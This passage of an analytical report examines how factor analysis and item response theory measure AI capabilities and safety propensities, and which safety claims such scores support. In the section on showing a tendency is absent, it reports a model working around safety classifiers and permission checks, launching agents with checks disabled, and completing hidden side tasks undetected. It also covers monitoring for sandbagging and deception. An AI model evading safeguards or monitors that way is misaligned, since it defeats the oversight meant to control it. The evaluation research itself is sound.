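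Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also built three short tests of 25 prompts each, whose rankings correlated with those from the full set at 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.89 for contextual harm and 0.83 for truthfulness. These correlations measure agreement with the full set, not with the factor. If the full truthfulness score correlates with its factor at 0.83 (the square root of 0.68) and the short test's additional error is unrelated to the factor, the short test correlates with the factor at only about 0.69. A precise score also doesn't show that an AI model answered as it normally would. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that a model that shifts all its answers when tested can look like an ordinary model with a different level of the factor.

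### One benchmark, several tendencies

A single benchmark can also contain several factors. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, asked whether one tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain the results in HELM Safety, a public set of safety tests. Four of its datasets seemed suitable, but on three of them AI models passed between 92% and 94% of the prompts on average, which left too little variation to analyze. On the fourth, HarmBench, the average was 67%.

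The researchers used results from 81 AI models on 398 HarmBench prompts. Of the prompts, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 are harmful requests placed inside a longer scenario, and 100 are requests for copyrighted text. For each of five different splits, the researchers hid a fifth of the results, fitted several IRT models to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. The table gives the average log-loss (lower is better). The last column converts it into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the fitted model gave to the actual result.

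| Fitted model | Log-loss on hidden results | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, two-parameter | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, equal discriminations | 0.330 | 72% |
| One dimension, three-parameter | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten dimensions without assigned prompts | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Three dimensions: direct, scenario, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions, one per topic | 0.255 | 77% |

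The first row makes the case against a single dimension look stronger than it is. A two-parameter model can reproduce anything that a model with equal discriminations can, so its much worse predictions suggest overfitting or a failed estimate. The fairer comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258. The three-dimensional model did better in every split, and it needs fewer parameters.

Much of the difference comes from the copyright prompts. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether an AI model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorized in training, not on whether it recognizes a harmful request. After they removed these prompts, two dimensions still predicted better than one in all five splits, but the second dimension reduced the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278, or from 75% to 76% in terms of the last column. They accept that this remaining difference doesn't by itself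 establish two distinct tendencies.

Of the three refusal dimensions, direct and scenario prompts correlate at 0.79, while copyright correlates at 0.45 with direct prompts and 0.60 with scenario prompts. If a general refusal factor loaded equally on all three, its ρ² would be about 0.83 and its γ 0.65, even with unlimited prompts of each kind. Without copyright, the correlation of 0.79 guarantees a ρ² of at least 0.88 and a γ of at least 0.76. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyzed 296 HarmBench prompts, about the number that remain when copyright is excluded, so their refusal factor probably avoids most of the indeterminacy that copyright prompts add.

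Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, using the kind of matching described earlier for people and chatbots. If HarmBench measured only one tendency, no differences between the developers should remain after matching models on a single overall score. Their main test found differences on 13 of the 398 prompts. When they instead matched models separately on direct, scenario and copyright prompts, only one prompt showed a difference. A second method found differences on 17 prompts after matching on the overall score and on two after matching separately.

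Combining unlike behaviors in one score can create such differences. For example, if one developer's models are stricter about copyright and the other's are stricter about everything else, models with equal totals will differ on particular prompts. But matching on narrower scores may hide genuine differences, because the researchers estimated each narrower score from the same prompts they were testing. Narrower scores also use fewer prompts, which makes the matching less accurate. The result is consistent with the combined score creating the differences, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the narrower matching hid genuine ones.

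The researchers list further limits. The AI models are a convenience sample, some come from the same developer, and 32 models are few for comparing individual prompts. Two language models judged the answers on a five-point scale, and an answer passed only if both gave it a perfect mark, so another judge or cutoff might change the factor structure. The study also covers only one release of one benchmark. It gives stronger support for reporting HarmBench's parts separately than for any particular number of refusal factors.

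### Differences near the ceiling

Factor scores can also seem to separate AI models that a benchmark barely distinguishes. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate "safety ability" to each of six benchmarks. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 prompts, 67 of 77 AI models responded safely more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The researchers present this spread as extra resolution among the safest AI models.

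Some of that resolution is real, since a safety rate of 95.7% means 43 unsafe answers and 99.9% means one. But the distances between abilities depend on the logistic curve, which stretches small differences near 100%, and the estimates are also less precise there. If all prompts have a discrimination of 1, the standard error of an AI model's ability is about 0.15 when it is expected to fail 43 prompts and about 1 when it is expected to fail one. An evaluator can distinguish 43 failures from one, but a ranking of AI models with one, two and three failures depends mostly on luck, even if their estimated abilities are far apart.

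These scores also depend on the assumption that each benchmark, including HarmBench, measures one dimension. The ability estimates rank AI models almost the same way as raw safety scores do, with correlations of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. They therefore add little evidence about which model is safer.

### Propensities as dispositions

Some researchers think a determinate factor would still be the wrong quantity. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, treat capabilities and propensities as dispositions, defined by what would happen under given conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because a hard enough blow would break it. To measure its fragility, an engineer varies the force and records how much it takes to break the glass.

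In the same way, they argue, a capability describes how behavior changes as a task becomes more demanding, and a propensity describes how behavior changes with incentives. They write the relation as

p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behavior, π the features of the situation and θ the properties of the AI system. A researcher first specifies which system is under test, since a model with safety filters differs from the same model without them. The next step is a hypothesis about which features of the situation matter. For giving in to a request for forbidden advice, these might be how well the user justifies the request, how urgent it seems and whether anyone appears to be watching. The researcher then puts each feature on a scale without looking at any AI model's results, varies the features and records how often the behavior occurs.

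A benchmark average can hide how pressure affects an AI model's behavior. Suppose two thirds of a benchmark's requests are plain and one third include an urgent plea. Model X refuses 90% of both kinds, while Model Y refuses all the plain requests but only 70% of the urgent ones. Both score 90%, although only Model Y refuses less often under pressure. Adding more requests in the same proportions would make the averages more precise but wouldn't reveal this difference.

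Voudouris and colleagues apply this criticism to uses of IRT in which researchers estimate difficulty from the results alone. A prompt then counts as difficult because many AI models failed it, and an AI model counts as having high ability because it passed prompts that others failed. Neither number shows what made the prompt hard. Both can also change when other AI models are added to the table, even though the original model's disposition hasn't changed. Voudouris is also a senior author of the later eight-benchmark study, which uses IRT in this way. That study uses the method mainly to summarize and shorten benchmarks and warns against treating its factors as validated, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to.

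The dispositional approach avoids one form of indeterminacy. A curve showing how often Model Y refuses at each level of urgency describes observable behavior, so researchers can draw it without inferring a common factor from correlations across AI models. But this works only for one behavior at a time and for features that researchers can measure. If they combine the curves for deception, harmful advice and power-seeking into a general "propensity for harm", they are again assuming a factor and need to know how well those curves determine it.

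The approach also depends on theories that don't yet exist. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which cues most strongly elicit deception, and they regard finding out as the main scientific task. Correlations are a sensible place to look for clues, so factor analysis is useful for exploration, but a factor is still not a measured response to incentives.

### When too much is as bad as too little

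The factor model and standard IRT share another assumption that suits capabilities better than propensities, which is that scores rise steadily with the latent variable. An AI model can't be too good at arithmetic, but it can be too cautious or too willing to take risks. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each question a lower limit bₗ and an upper limit bᵤ. In a simplified form, the chance of success is

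P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − bₗ)) × σ(a(bᵤ − θ))

where σ is the logistic curve from the two-parameter model. The first curve penalizes too little of the propensity and the second penalizes too much. The factor A makes the chance exactly 1 halfway between the limits, and the researchers make the curves steeper for narrow ranges so that the chance stays near one half at each limit. If the upper limit is infinitely high, the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model.

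One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff, $15. On a scale where higher numbers mean more aversion to risk, the limits are −3 and 1. With a basic slope of 1, the full formula gives an AI model a 100% chance of choosing well at −1, 90% at 0, 54% at 1 and 4% at 3.

Ordinary factor analysis can entirely miss a relation in which both too little and too much of a propensity lead to failure. If AI models are spread evenly around the middle of the range, those with too little fail as often as those with too much, so the correlation between the propensity and success is zero. The loading is then also zero, even though the propensity fully explains the results. Refusal shows a similar pattern across benchmarks, because an AI model has to refuse enough to do well on HarmBench but not so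 much that it does poorly on OR-Bench-Hard.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 assign the limits using written descriptions of seven levels, from −3 to +3, rather than estimating them from AI models' results. An AI model's estimated position therefore depends on the descriptions and on how GPT-4.1 applied them, but not on which other models are in the study. This independence from the other models meets one of Voudouris's demands.

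The researchers tested four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, avoiding company, and answering beyond one's knowledge. They wrote about 250 easy questions for each and gave them to 12 AI models, with instructions that pushed each model toward one end of the scale or the other. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the instructed and estimated levels correlated at 0.9 or more. The method therefore detects deliberate changes well, but for avoiding company only four of the 12 models reached 0.9, and one had a correlation of just 0.12. Because instructions change the estimates so easily, each estimate applies only to a model with a particular system prompt.

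In a more demanding test, the researchers used a statistical classifier to predict which questions each of 12 AI models would answer correctly. They described questions from six existing benchmarks by 18 kinds of ability the questions require and, in one version, also by three propensities. On a benchmark the classifier hadn't seen, adding the propensities improved its AUROC by 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of the 12 AI models (p = 0.0068). AUROC is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so the classifier ordered about two more pairs in every hundred correctly. On new questions from benchmarks it had seen, the gain was only 0.0015 and wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.38).

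Even the larger gain is modest evidence for propensity scores. The added information described the questions, so the gain shows that a question's demands on caution or risk-taking can help predict results. It isn't a direct test of whether an AI model's own estimated propensity helps predict them. The results were also correct or incorrect answers on tests, such as those for law-school admission and reasoning about time, rather than measures of harmful behavior.

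A follow-up paper, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to 28 propensities, including need for power, Machiavellianism and altruism. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 questions, each with an intended range, and GPT-5.1 then judged the range for each question without seeing the intended one. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions, and both limits were within one level for 83.2%. The rate of exact matches varied from 62% for cooperativeness to 6% for psychopathy. This comparison checks only whether two language models read the descriptions similarly. Romero and colleagues haven't yet estimated any AI model's position on the 28 scales, and they leave open whether related propensities, such as need for power and valuing power, are distinct in AI.

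### Answering habits that look like traits

In tests of personality and attitudes to risk, a determinate propensity factor can be mistaken for something else. Meyer and colleagues compared 56 language models with large samples of people and concluded that the models' apparent psychological profiles are largely artifacts of the tests. The models' answers reflected response biases, such as a tendency to agree, more than the traits the tests were supposed to measure.

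Part of Meyer and colleagues' evidence is that a test's response orthogonality almost entirely predicts how reliable the test appears when given to language models. Response orthogonality is the proportion of questions on which the trait and the bias push the answer in opposite directions rather than the same one. For example, an outgoing respondent should disagree with "I prefer to be alone", but a respondent who agrees with everything won't.

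For example, suppose AI models differ only in how readily they agree, and their answers to any two of ten statements correlate at 0.5. If agreeing always counts as a sign of the trait, the usual reliability coefficient (Cronbach's alpha) is 0.91. If five of the statements are instead worded so that disagreeing counts as a sign of the trait, then after the usual reverse scoring, answers to oppositely worded statements correlate at −0.5 and the coefficient falls below zero.

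The determinacy coefficient, by contrast, doesn't reveal this problem, because reversing a score changes the sign of its loading but not its size. ρ² is therefore 0.91 in both versions. The ten answers determine a factor very well, but that factor is readiness to agree. An analyst can discover this only by checking the signs of the loadings. Before reverse scoring, "I enjoy parties" and "I prefer to be alone" should have loadings of opposite sign if the factor is outgoingness, and of the same sign if it is a habit of agreeing. If all the statements are worded in the same direction, the two explanations predict the same loadings.

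*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about such tests. In repeated tests in several languages, profiles contained stable information about which AI model was answering, although they identified the model less well across languages than within one. The paper doesn't present this as proof of personality, and it describes the validity of human tests for AI as provisional. Its results are compatible with those of Meyer and colleagues, because a response bias can be stable and differ between AI models, so a profile can identify a model reliably without measuring the traits named in it.

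## Which safety claims the scores can support

A questionnaire can determine a factor almost perfectly even if the factor is only a habit of agreeing, so a high ρ² doesn't by itself justify a safety claim. A low ρ² doesn't rule out every claim either, because some claims don't depend on the factor. The table lists the evidence needed for each of five kinds of claim. Calculations below without a citation are this report's own.

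| Claim | What the latent score must provide | What other evidence the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| One AI model ranks above another | High determinacy among the AI models compared, and scores from a single fit | A direct comparison, if the claim is about one particular task |
| An AI model is below a dangerous threshold | A gap several times larger than √(1 − ρ²) | A test of the dangerous task itself |
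| Progress has doubled in speed | Units of equal size along the whole scale | The same acceleration on measures built in other ways, and evidence of its cause |
| An AI model will cause more harm in use | A stable correlation with harm, but not a determinate factor | Correct predictions for cases the forecaster held back |
| An AI model lacks a harmful tendency | Nothing sufficient, because the score is relative | Counts of the behavior under varied conditions, and the monitor's detection rate |

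### Ranking

Ranking AI models requires the least from a scale, because stretching or compressing the scale doesn't change the order. It still requires high determinacy among the models an evaluator wants to rank. The general capability factor is determinate enough to rank old models against new ones, but often not to rank frontier models of similar capability.

The scores must also come from the same fit. In July 2026, Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 at 162.1 on its index and Claude Mythos 5 at 161.3, and called them statistically indistinguishable. By September, Anthropic had added data and refitted the index, and their scores were 160.73 and 159.46. Neither model had changed, but each score had moved by more than the July gap between them. Comparing July's 162.1 for Opus 5 with September's 161.98 for Claude Mythos 5.1 would put Opus 5 ahead, but in the September fit, Mythos 5.1 leads by 1.25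 points.

The published intervals, which reflect the spread among refits on four fifths of the benchmarks, may also be too narrow for this purpose. For a simple average of independent results, that spread is half the standard error, because every refit keeps most of the same data. If the index behaves like an average and Anthropic doesn't correct for this, its intervals should be about twice as wide to account for the choice of benchmarks. The share of refits in which one AI model leads another would be more useful for comparing them than two separate intervals, because removing a benchmark changes both scores.

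### A threshold half a standard deviation away

Suppose a developer sets a danger threshold on a factor, and a new AI model's factor score is half a standard deviation below it. If ρ² is 0.73, as it is for two equally good safety tests that correlate at 0.58, the posterior is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of √0.27, or 0.52. The threshold is then 0.5/0.52 = 0.96 posterior standard deviations above the score. On the posterior position, there is about a 17% chance that the AI model is really above the threshold. If ρ² is 0.96, the posterior standard deviation is 0.2, so the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above the score and the chance is 0.6%.

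The gap must be measured in standard deviations of the factor. If software has rescaled the scores to a variance of 1, a gap of half a unit on the new scale is only 0.43 standard deviations of the factor when ρ² is 0.73, and the chance rises to 21%.

A developer can make up for low determinacy with a wider safety margin, but it will then flag more safe models as possibly dangerous. At a ρ² of 0.73, a model's score must be 1.21 standard deviations below the threshold to bring the chance that the model is truly above it down to 1%. If the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, 7% of AI models are truly above it, but the developer would have to treat 37% as possibly dangerous. At a ρ² of 0.96, it would have to treat 15% that way.

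A defender of the alternative solution position rejects the 17% figure. Every valid factor is the score plus 0.52u, where u is a variable that the tests do not determine, so this AI model, like Model 4 earlier, is over the threshold on some valid factors and under it on others. Once an analyst has chosen a factor, the AI model's position on it is fixed. A probability of 17% would require weights on the valid factors, which the tests do not provide. Defenders of the posterior position get the weights by assuming that there is one real factor and that positions on it follow a normal distribution, which is the assumption in dispute.

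Higher determinacy doesn't fully answer this objection for a single AI model. At a ρ² of 0.96, the model is over the threshold if its u is above 2.5. Among 134 models with normally distributed u, the highest value is usually about 2.6, and an analyst can build a valid factor that assigns that value to this model. So raising ρ² makes a model less likely to cross the threshold on any given factor, but it can't establish that this model is under the threshold on every factor.

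Both positions also leave a practical gap, because the threshold is on a general factor but the danger comes from a particular ability. Suppose the ability to do the dangerous task correlates at 0.9 with the factor. Even with a ρ² of 0.96, the scores then leave 22% of that ability's variance unexplained. If the AI model's expected ability is half a standard deviation below the dangerous level, there is a 14% chance that its actual ability is above it. The equivalent chance for the factor is 0.6%. Testing the dangerous task itself would reduce the 14%, whereas adding more benchmarks of general capability would barely change it.

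### Forecasting harm in deployment

Forecasts depend much less on determinacy. Let y be an outcome outside the tests, such as each AI model's rate of confirmed harmful incidents after release, with a variance of 1. Any valid factor is ξ̂ + √(1 − ρ²) u, so its correlation with y is

cov(ξ̂, y) + √(1 − ρ²) cov(u, y)

The first term comes straight from the data. The second is unknown, though it has limits. Since u is unrelated to the tests, it can be related only to the part of y that the tests don't predict. If R² is the share of y's variance that the tests predict together, that part has a standard deviation of √(1 − R²), and cov(u, y) can't exceed it in either direction. The correlation between the factor and y is therefore within

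cov(ξ̂, y) ± √((1 − ρ²)(1 − R²))

This is the general form of the range that the earlier job-performance example used.

Suppose a propensity score correlates at 0.4 with incidents, ρ² is 0.73, and the separate tests add no predictive power beyond the score. Then R² is 0.4², or 0.16. The score's standard deviation is √0.73 = 0.85, so the first term is 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34. The second is √(0.27 × 0.84) = 0.48. The factor's correlation with incidents can therefore be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.82. This range includes valid factors that predict incidents very well and others on which AI models with more incidents tend to score slightly lower.

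A forecaster can rely on the score's observed correlation with the outcome, which is 0.4 whichever factor is real, or if none is. An insurer could therefore set premiums from the score without taking a view on what it measures. The forecast is only modestly accurate, since a correlation of 0.4 orders about 63% of pairs of AI models correctly if both variables are normal. Its accuracy is also easy to overestimate from a small sample. With 30 independent AI models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.4 runs from 0.05 to 0.66.

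The factor matters when a claim goes beyond the observed correlation. If an evaluator replaces the tests with new ones that "measure the same factor", the new score may not correlate at 0.4 with incidents. If a developer trains an AI model to score lower, incidents will fall only if the training changes whatever causes them. Anyone claiming that the trait itself produces the harm has to account for the fact that its correlation with incidents could be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.82. Predicting incidents better also narrows this range. If the separate tests together predicted incidents with an R² of 0.5, and the score's correlation were still 0.4, the range would be −0.03 to 0.71.

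### Whether capability has units

A claim about the speed of AI progress requires more than scores that put models in the right order. To say that the rate of progress doubled, an analyst must assume that a point gained at the top of the scale represents the same amount of capability as a point gained lower down. Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that no existing scale of AI capability justifies this assumption.

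Lewis's argument starts from two links, one between test results and what the tests measure, and one between what the tests measure and what people care about. Approximate links are enough for ranking. Someone who gets six of ten mathematics questions right is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four. But these scores don't justify concluding that the first person is 50% better, because that would require both links to be almost exact.

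How large an improvement in time horizon looks depends on the units. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that an AI model completes in 50% of attempts. Lewis cites 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. In minutes, that increase is larger than the entire increase from zero to Opus 4.5. In doublings, it is only 1.3, compared with 8.2 from one minute to 293. Both scales rank the models in the same order, and the results give no reason to prefer either as a scale of capability.

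The units of Epoch AI's index depend on the assumed shape of its curve. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because index values correlate at about 0.97 with plain ranks, so most curves give a similar overall picture.

The larger problem is that benchmarks change along with AI models. Designers want tests that separate current models, so they keep making new ones suited to what those models can do. An apparent acceleration in capability could therefore come from the change in benchmarks. The fitting procedure can distinguish real acceleration from this effect only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the capability scale could be stretched arbitrarily and still fit the data, so the distances between scores would have no fixed meaning.

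Lewis applies this to the acceleration that both the index and time horizons show in 2024. Reasoning models arrived that year, along with many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit such models. Benchmarks from 2024 onward are about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. The time-horizon tests also combine a set of short tasks with a set of longer ones that probably separate AI models more sharply, and the trend bends near the point where the two sets meet. The two measures may therefore share a distortion instead of confirming each other. Lewis considers this explanation consistent with the data but far from established.

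A simpler IRT model, in which all questions have the same discrimination, does provide real intervals. But these are intervals in the log-odds of answering test questions correctly, which is still only loosely related to being capable.

Several replies limit the argument. Lewis concedes that people can often rank large intervals as well as levels, so they can still claim that one decade's progress exceeded one month's. To turn a doubling of speed into steady progress, a stretching of the scale would also have to make each recent point count for half as much as an earlier one. That is plausible over decades of progress and many changes of benchmark, but harder to believe over a few months with the same tests. Agreement among measures built in different ways also supports a claim of acceleration, though Lewis notes that one such check, the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration in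 2024.

Early thermometers are a more hopeful comparison. Neither mercury nor alcohol expands perfectly evenly as it warms, so thermometers filled with them gave different values for the same temperature interval until physicists refined their theories and instruments together. Lewis answers that measures of AI differ from one another far more than thermometers did and lack fixed points such as freezing and boiling.

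Some questions about speed also don't depend on the scale's units. If a second developer reaches in October the level a first developer reached in April, it is six months behind on any scale that preserves order. Converting a score into months of progress does depend on units if the score is higher than any before it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* makes this conversion for the jump to Claude Mythos Preview. By Anthropic's figures, the earlier trend was about 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, which is about five months of progress. That conversion extends the trend line beyond the scores of all earlier AI models, so it assumes the units are equal, which Lewis disputes.

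### How Anthropic uses its index

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that its AI models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. Anthropic assesses the second condition by checking for a sustained doubling in the speed of progress that is attributable to AI, and the slope of the index is evidence about this condition.

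When Anthropic introduced the measure in April 2026, it fitted the index to about 300 AI models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It kept only its own AI models that had advanced the frontier and fitted one line before a chosen break and another after it. It then divided the later slope by the earlier one. Placing the break at each of the three AI models before Mythos Preview gave the ratios of 1.86 to 4.3 mentioned in the opening section. Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, and few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well.

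Most of that range was above the level of concern, yet Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled its speed. It gave four reasons:

- Interviews with staff traced the gains it could identify to human research.
- The slope measured the work that went into Mythos Preview, not what Mythos Preview would contribute to later AI models.
- Staff reported being about four times as productive with it, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double overall progress, because research also needs computing power.
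- Early reports of major discoveries by the AI model shrank on inspection.

The slope of the index was a warning sign, but these reasons all come from other evidence. That is reasonable, since a slope alone can't show what caused it. However, outsiders can't check the interviews, which Anthropic considers the most direct evidence.

Later system cards used the trend for reassurance. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5's capabilities as on the expected trendline. The July and September cards put recent AI models above the historical line but on roughly the same path as Mythos Preview, so "on trend" can refer to either the historical line or that newer path. In September, Anthropic also suggested that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump that raised the whole line, after which progress continued at the old pace.

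The published figures allow a rough test of that suggestion. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 came out about three months apart and differ by 2.52 points, a rate of about 10 points a year. The old pace was 13.6 points a year, and a doubled pace would be 27. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the published intervals put the true rate between −18 and 38 points a year, a range that includes both paces. The scores share benchmarks, so their errors probably correlate, but the correlation would have to be at least about 0.65 to exclude a doubled pace. Wider intervals, for the reason given under ranking, would make a doubled pace even harder to exclude. The September data are consistent with a one-time jump, but they are too imprecise to be evidence against continued acceleration.

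METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, later reached a different interpretation with more data in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' AI models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its AI models are less tuned to benchmarks.

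A one-time jump could explain part of the measured acceleration. If progress continued at 13.6 points a year but one AI model added 5.8 points partway through, a line fitted to that year's scores would be up to 1.6 times as steep as before. That is below the estimate of 1.9 but inside its interval. So even with METR's data, the index can't clearly distinguish a single jump from a lasting change of pace.

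The estimated ratio of 1.9 is also close to the policy's threshold of 2. Treating the interval as a posterior distribution on a logarithmic scale gives a 37% chance that the ratio exceeds 2 if the distribution is centered on 1.9, and a 56% chance if it is centered on the middle of the interval. The policy also concerns acceleration due to AI. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, which would make the AI-driven pace about 1.7 times the old one. On that assumption, the overall ratio would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to have doubled the pace, and the chance of this is between 14% and 28%. All these figures assume that the index's units are valid.

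*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a result this close to a threshold was reported publicly as a plain statement. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the AI models of mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

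Press reports omitted a different qualification, that METR's conclusion was about well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the finding as development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

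The dispute continued with the next release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to Anthropic's decision not to apply its automated-research threshold to Claude Mythos 5.2, given METR's estimate from a few days earlier. The objection is reasonable for the acceleration condition, because a central estimate near 2 is too high to confidently rule that condition out. It doesn't apply to the replacement condition, because a slope doesn't measure replacement. METR (2026) considered it unlikely, though uncertain, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, based on performance in research tasks and information from Anthropic.

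### Claims that a tendency is absent

A factor score can't show that a harmful tendency is absent, because it compares AI models only with one another. The factor model sets the average to 0 and the variance to 1. Suppose three AI models deceive users in 1%, 2% and 3% of conversations, and three others do so in 31%, 32% and 33%. Standardizing the rates within each group gives scores of −1.22, 0 and 1.22 in both groups. An AI model that deceives users in 31% of conversations therefore gets the same low score as one that does so in 1%.

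Factor analysis can miss a tendency that all AI models share. The ADeLe Team, a group that builds evaluation scales, points out in a criticism of factor analysis for capabilities that factors come from differences between AI models. If nearly every AI model of a generation has an ability, or nearly every one lacks it, the ability accounts for little variance and no factor appears. The same applies to propensities, so if all the AI models in a table flatter their users equally, the analysis will find no flattery factor.

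IRT does somewhat better because it predicts each AI model's absolute chance of failing each prompt, but these predictions apply only to prompts like the ones in the test.

A claim that a model does not show a behavior needs to be based on counts of cases. If a monitor that catches every instance of the behavior finds none in N independent cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the behavior's rate is about 3/N. Three million cases with no detections would therefore support a claim that the rate is below one in a million. If the monitor catches only a tenth of instances, the evaluator needs 30 million such cases to support the same claim.

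Anthropic's September card provides some evidence of this kind. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, or launched other agents with the checks disabled. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging or long-term strategic deception. But Mythos 5.1 was also among the most capable AI models Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which Anthropic treated as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If it is, the fact that monitoring found no sandbagging or deception is weaker evidence that neither occurred.

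The test conditions matter as much as the count. Voudouris and colleagues criticize red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior, for sampling a small and deliberately extreme set of situations. If a model misbehaves in these tests, the result shows that the behavior is possible but not how common it is. If the model behaves well, the result doesn't show what it would do under other incentives. They suggest systematically varying the incentives in harmless tasks that share the relevant features with dangerous ones, measuring how behavior changes, and extrapolating to situations that nobody can ethically test. The extrapolation is only as reliable as the theory of which features matter, so it can support a claim that the tendency is rare under stated conditions, but not that it is absent everywhere.

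### Evidence that does not rest on a factor

The simplest alternative is to test the AI model directly on the task in question. Anthropic's CoBench gives an AI model a past snapshot of the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages, and asks it to find the root cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another AI model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks that an AI model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

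This result is evidence about research work that doesn't depend on assuming one ability lies behind all benchmarks. It also ranks the models differently from the index, with Mythos 5.1 scoring slightly worse than Opus 5. Anthropic suspects the test is at fault, because Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations and staff found it somewhat more useful. Direct tests thus have their own measurement error, and the 85% mark is a judgment. Diagnosing faults is also only one part of research.

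Direct tests are better at ruling an ability out than at establishing it. By July, Opus 5 exceeded the marks for top human performance on all but two of Anthropic's older research tasks. It made one program 449 times as fast, where a 300-fold speed-up corresponds to about 40 hours of human work. Anthropic concluded that these tasks could no longer show that the model fell short of its threshold, but it didn't conclude that Opus 5 could replace researchers, because the remaining obstacles were abilities the tasks didn't require. METR found a similar pattern in Mythos 5.1, which did very well on a race to train a small language model but stayed below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual argument.

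**Held-out prediction.** An evaluator can also judge a score by how well it predicts results that weren't used to calculate it. This avoids both kinds of indeterminacy, because predictions for new tests don't change when an analyst rotates the axes or chooses another valid factor to interpret the same fit. The held-out cases should resemble the intended use. If an evaluator removes AI models at random, closely related models stay in the data and make prediction easy. Removing all of one developer's models, or every model released after a certain date, tests more fairly how the score will perform on the next release.

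**Scales built from task demands.** ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", starts from the tasks instead of the correlations. Its developers defined 18 abilities in advance, including attention, comprehension, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different sciences. For each ability, experts wrote a rubric that describes what a task requires at each level. A language model uses the rubrics to rate each question, and the researchers plot how often an AI model succeeds at each level of demand. Adding other AI models to the comparison therefore doesn't change the resulting profile, though it can change a factor score or an index value.

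Separating the demands also shows that some benchmarks measure something other than their names suggest. The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks were claimed to measure with what their questions required. The highest overlap was 40%, for a set of science problems, and nine benchmarks had none.

The developers used the scales to predict which questions each of 15 language models would answer correctly, and the scales worked reasonably well. The average AUROC was 0.82 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 on tasks the predictor had never seen, where it ranged from 0.73 to 0.85. The small drop is encouraging because evaluators usually care about tasks that aren't in the benchmark. On unfamiliar tasks, the predicted probabilities differed from actual success rates by an average of 0.022, compared with 0.075 for a language model trained to make the same predictions. That language model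 was almost as good, though, at ranking answers by how likely they were to be correct.

An evaluator can rate the demands of a dangerous task without asking any AI model to carry it out, which is the method's main attraction for safety claims. The evaluator could then use a model's results on harmless tasks with similar demands to forecast whether it would succeed at the dangerous one. But at an AUROC of 0.80, one in five pairs of a success and a failure is ranked in the wrong order, which is too many for a claim about a single catastrophic task. The published results also come from ordinary benchmarks and from AI models that predate the team's March 2025 preprint. The team is asking others to help extend the scales to stronger AI models and agents.

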